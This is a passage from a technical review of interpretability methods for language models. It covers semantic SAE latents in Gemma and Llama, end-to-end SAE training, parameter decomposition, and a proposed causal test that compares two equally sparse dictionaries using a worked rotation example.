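A latent counted as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and embedding, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. About a quarter of the latents in each Gemma model qualified based on the tokens they promote. The exact share means little because the cut-offs came from the medians of one layer, but the pattern across layers held when the cut-offs changed. In Gemma, semantic latents were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama, latents tied to input tokens were common in the early layers and nearly absent later, while latents that promote particular tokens rose from almost none to over half in the final layer.

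Liu and Deng checked these predictions by ablation. Removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position. Latents with a predicted role in attention also affected it more than comparison latents did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 for queries and 9 to 37 for keys.

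This is good evidence that many SAE directions line up with weights that read them, but part of the result follows from how Liu and Deng selected the latents. A latent's direct effect on a token's score is roughly its activation times the dot product of its direction with that token's unembedding vector, and they selected latents for which some of those dot products stand out. In the attention test, they matched comparison latents on the length of the decoder direction, but used the prompt on which the selected latent fires most strongly. Ablating the selected latent therefore probably changed the network's activations more than ablating a comparison latent did.

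The number of latents specialised for attention also rises and falls every two layers in Gemma-2, which alternates between two types of attention, but not in Llama. Liu and Deng take this as a sign that SAE latents reflect the network's architecture. However, the pattern could come from the attention weights alone, since any directions passed through the same weights might produce it. Repeating the calculation with random directions would show whether they do.

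Token scores can expose some mixtures of features. A blend of "freezer" and "trust" would promote two unrelated groups of tokens and would probably fail the similarity criteria, but a blend of related features could pass. One semantic latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" together, and the criteria can't determine whether the network uses these as one feature.

### Training dictionaries on downstream effect

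To keep SAEs from learning patterns that later layers ignore, Braun and colleagues trained them end to end. They inserted the reconstruction into the network, kept the network's weights fixed, and minimised

KL(ŷ, y) + sparsity penalty.

Here y and ŷ are the next-token probabilities from the original and altered networks, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. A third version adds the squared error between the two networks' activations at every later layer. The three SAEs have similar effects on GPT-2 small's loss.

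| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use many latents to represent patterns that have little effect on the network's predictions. The result supports this conclusion, and doubling the training data or enlarging the dictionary didn't noticeably help the ordinary SAEs. Training an SAE end to end takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary one.

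However, SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different latents from different seeds. If a direction u has no effect on later layers, adding any multiple of it to a latent's direction leaves the output unchanged. One run could therefore learn d + u and another d − u. If d and u are perpendicular and equal in length, the two latents have a cosine of 0 but affect the output identically. For SAEs trained this way, a researcher should compare the latents' downstream effects as well as their directions.

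Output-only SAEs also produced activations at later layers far from the original ones. Braun and colleagues see a risk that the altered network reaches the same answer by a different computation. They may be right, but large errors at later layers don't prove it, because each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a running vector. A component that every later layer ignores would stay in that vector and count as an error at each of them.

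Adding reconstruction of the later layers to the objective brought the errors at those layers close to those of ordinary SAEs and restored agreement between seeds. Some of the resulting latents were close to ordinary ones, while another group pointed in very different directions. This version is the best compromise of the three, but reproducing the output evidently doesn't determine a dictionary by itself, because the runs agreed only with extra reconstruction terms chosen by the researcher.

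*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reduces the compute needed by training on reconstruction first and adding the KL term only in a short final stage. Its results on SAEBench's interpretability measures were mixed. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and makes small changes to the network's weights so that the network works better with the SAE's reconstructions. This may be useful in practice, but it can't show that the original network used the dictionary, because the network was trained to fit it.

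### Looking for the units in the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that decomposing one layer's activations is likely to yield "features of the activations" rather than features of the model. They take the features of the model to be those in the decomposition that makes the network's whole causal graph as simple as possible.

Their example of a network that approximates x² shows how much the directions that describe a layer's activations can differ from those the network uses. Ten neurons each compute ReLU(ax + b) with different constants, and the next layer sums their outputs with weights w. As x varies, the activation vector traces a path through up to ten dimensions, but the next layer uses only its component along w. An SAE or principal component analysis would describe the path and probably miss w. In a large layer, thousands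 of such circuits could overlap, and the directions an SAE found might look interpretable because each is active on inputs related to one circuit.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* draws the stronger conclusion that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. In the x² example, the one direction the network uses can't reconstruct the ten-dimensional path, and any dictionary that can must contain directions the network doesn't use. If real layers are like this, it is a mistake to require a canonical dictionary to reconstruct the activations.

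Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ,

where each piece reads its input along v and writes along u. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token. Training then requires the output to survive the removal of the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

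This requirement discourages splitting. If training replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies and only one copy counted as necessary on each input, a partial removal would leave several unneeded copies switched on, and together they would distort the output. In the experiments, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold. In the transcoders used for comparison, which are SAE-like networks that learn to imitate a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

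A finite set of units should produce a plateau like this, and SAEs on the Gemini embeddings haven't shown one. But an equal count doesn't prove that the runs found the same pieces. By a looser criterion, the main decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 matter at each token. Keeping only the pieces that matter raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. The pieces treated as unimportant can also do serious damage in some combinations. A search for a harmful combination raised the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

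Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, so they are not atomic. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders under the usual training objectives, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on matched objectives.

### The reply from those who study activations

In the discussion below Chughtai and Bushnaq's post, several researchers defend activations as a starting point. They argue that a layer's activations contain all the information the later layers use for their prediction, and that interventions can then separate the features a network uses from patterns in the text that it does not use. One commenter notes that the x² example is fairly easy to solve, because the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is always a multiple of w, so principal component analysis of the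 gradients finds the right direction.

Another reply is that the choice between "red" and "red square" may matter less than it seems. The effects of "red square" and "red circle" add up to the effect of "red", so someone who wants to know which concepts a network represents can work with either. Another commenter argues that weights alone can't supply meaning, and that nobody can judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are.

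Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that much of this reasoning would also justify using raw neurons, which contain all the same information. If researchers need the downstream computation to find the right features, then activations alone aren't enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq also agree that their argument is not conclusive.

The objection succeeds on the narrow question of a canonical basis, because identical activations can feed different computations. But it doesn't show that activation directions are irrelevant, because weights act on activations. Parameter decomposition also relies on activations, since its second network takes them as input, and researchers label each piece by the text on which it matters.

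A researcher could also use the two approaches to check each other by computing v·d for each SAE direction d and every piece of the next layer's weights. If the SAE has found the units that the layer uses, each direction should have large products with only a few pieces, fewer than mixtures of the same directions would have.

### Two dictionaries with equal reconstruction and sparsity

A causal test of a dictionary should use as its control a rival that describes the activations equally well. The design proposed here is to intervene with equal strength along the directions of each dictionary and measure which gives simpler and more separable effects.

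Suppose two features are active on every input, along a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). The first has strengths spread evenly between 2 and 4, and the second between 1 and 2. Dictionary A contains these two directions. Dictionary B rotates both by 37 degrees, to b₁ = (0.8, −0.6) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Its strengths are

w₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and w₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂,

which are always positive here. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, with two active latents and an average total strength of 4.5. Reconstruction and sparsity can't choose between them.

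Suppose the next layer has two linear readouts, y₁ = h·a₁ and y₂ = h·a₂, and the network then computes f = ReLU(y₁ − 3) + ReLU(y₂ − 1.5). Starting from the average input, (3, 1.5), the researcher moves the activation vector by 0.5 along each direction, and then along both directions of a dictionary at once.

| Push | Change in y₁ | Change in y₂ | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
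| a₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ and a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b₁ | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| b₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

All four directions would pass an ordinary causal test, since pushing along any one of them moves the pair of readouts by the same total distance, 0.5. But each direction in A changes one readout, while each direction in B changes both.

But the readouts alone can't show which dictionary the network uses, because someone could define new readouts as 0.8y₁ − 0.6y₂ and 0.6y₁ + 0.8y₂, and B would then look perfectly separable. A linear readout has no preferred axes unless something else in the network supplies them, as the nonlinear function f does here. The effects on f don't depend on how anyone combines the readouts. In dictionary A, the separate effects add up to the joint effect, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. In dictionary B, they add up to 1.1, but the joint effect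 is 0.8.

On a language model, the researcher could take two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and number of active latents, and focus on the latents in each that have no match in the other. The researcher would push activations along these latents' directions and measure the effects on downstream neurons, which would be suitable outputs because each applies its nonlinearity separately. The measurements would be how many neurons each push appreciably affects, and how much the effect of pushing along directions together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Pushes should stay within the range that real activations reach, because an unusually large one could trigger computations that the network never performs on real text.

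As a control, the researcher would repeat the measurements after taking pairs of latents that often fire together and rotating each pair's directions within the plane they span, as in dictionary B. If the rotated directions had equally simple effects on later layers, those effects would be no reason to prefer the original directions, and the unit might be the plane itself. If the original directions had clearly simpler effects across many pairs, that would support them in a way that reconstruction and ordinary ablation cannot.

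The test could also favour compounds. If the next layer in the toy network looks up a name for each coloured shape, pushing along "blue square" should have simpler effects than pushing along "blue".
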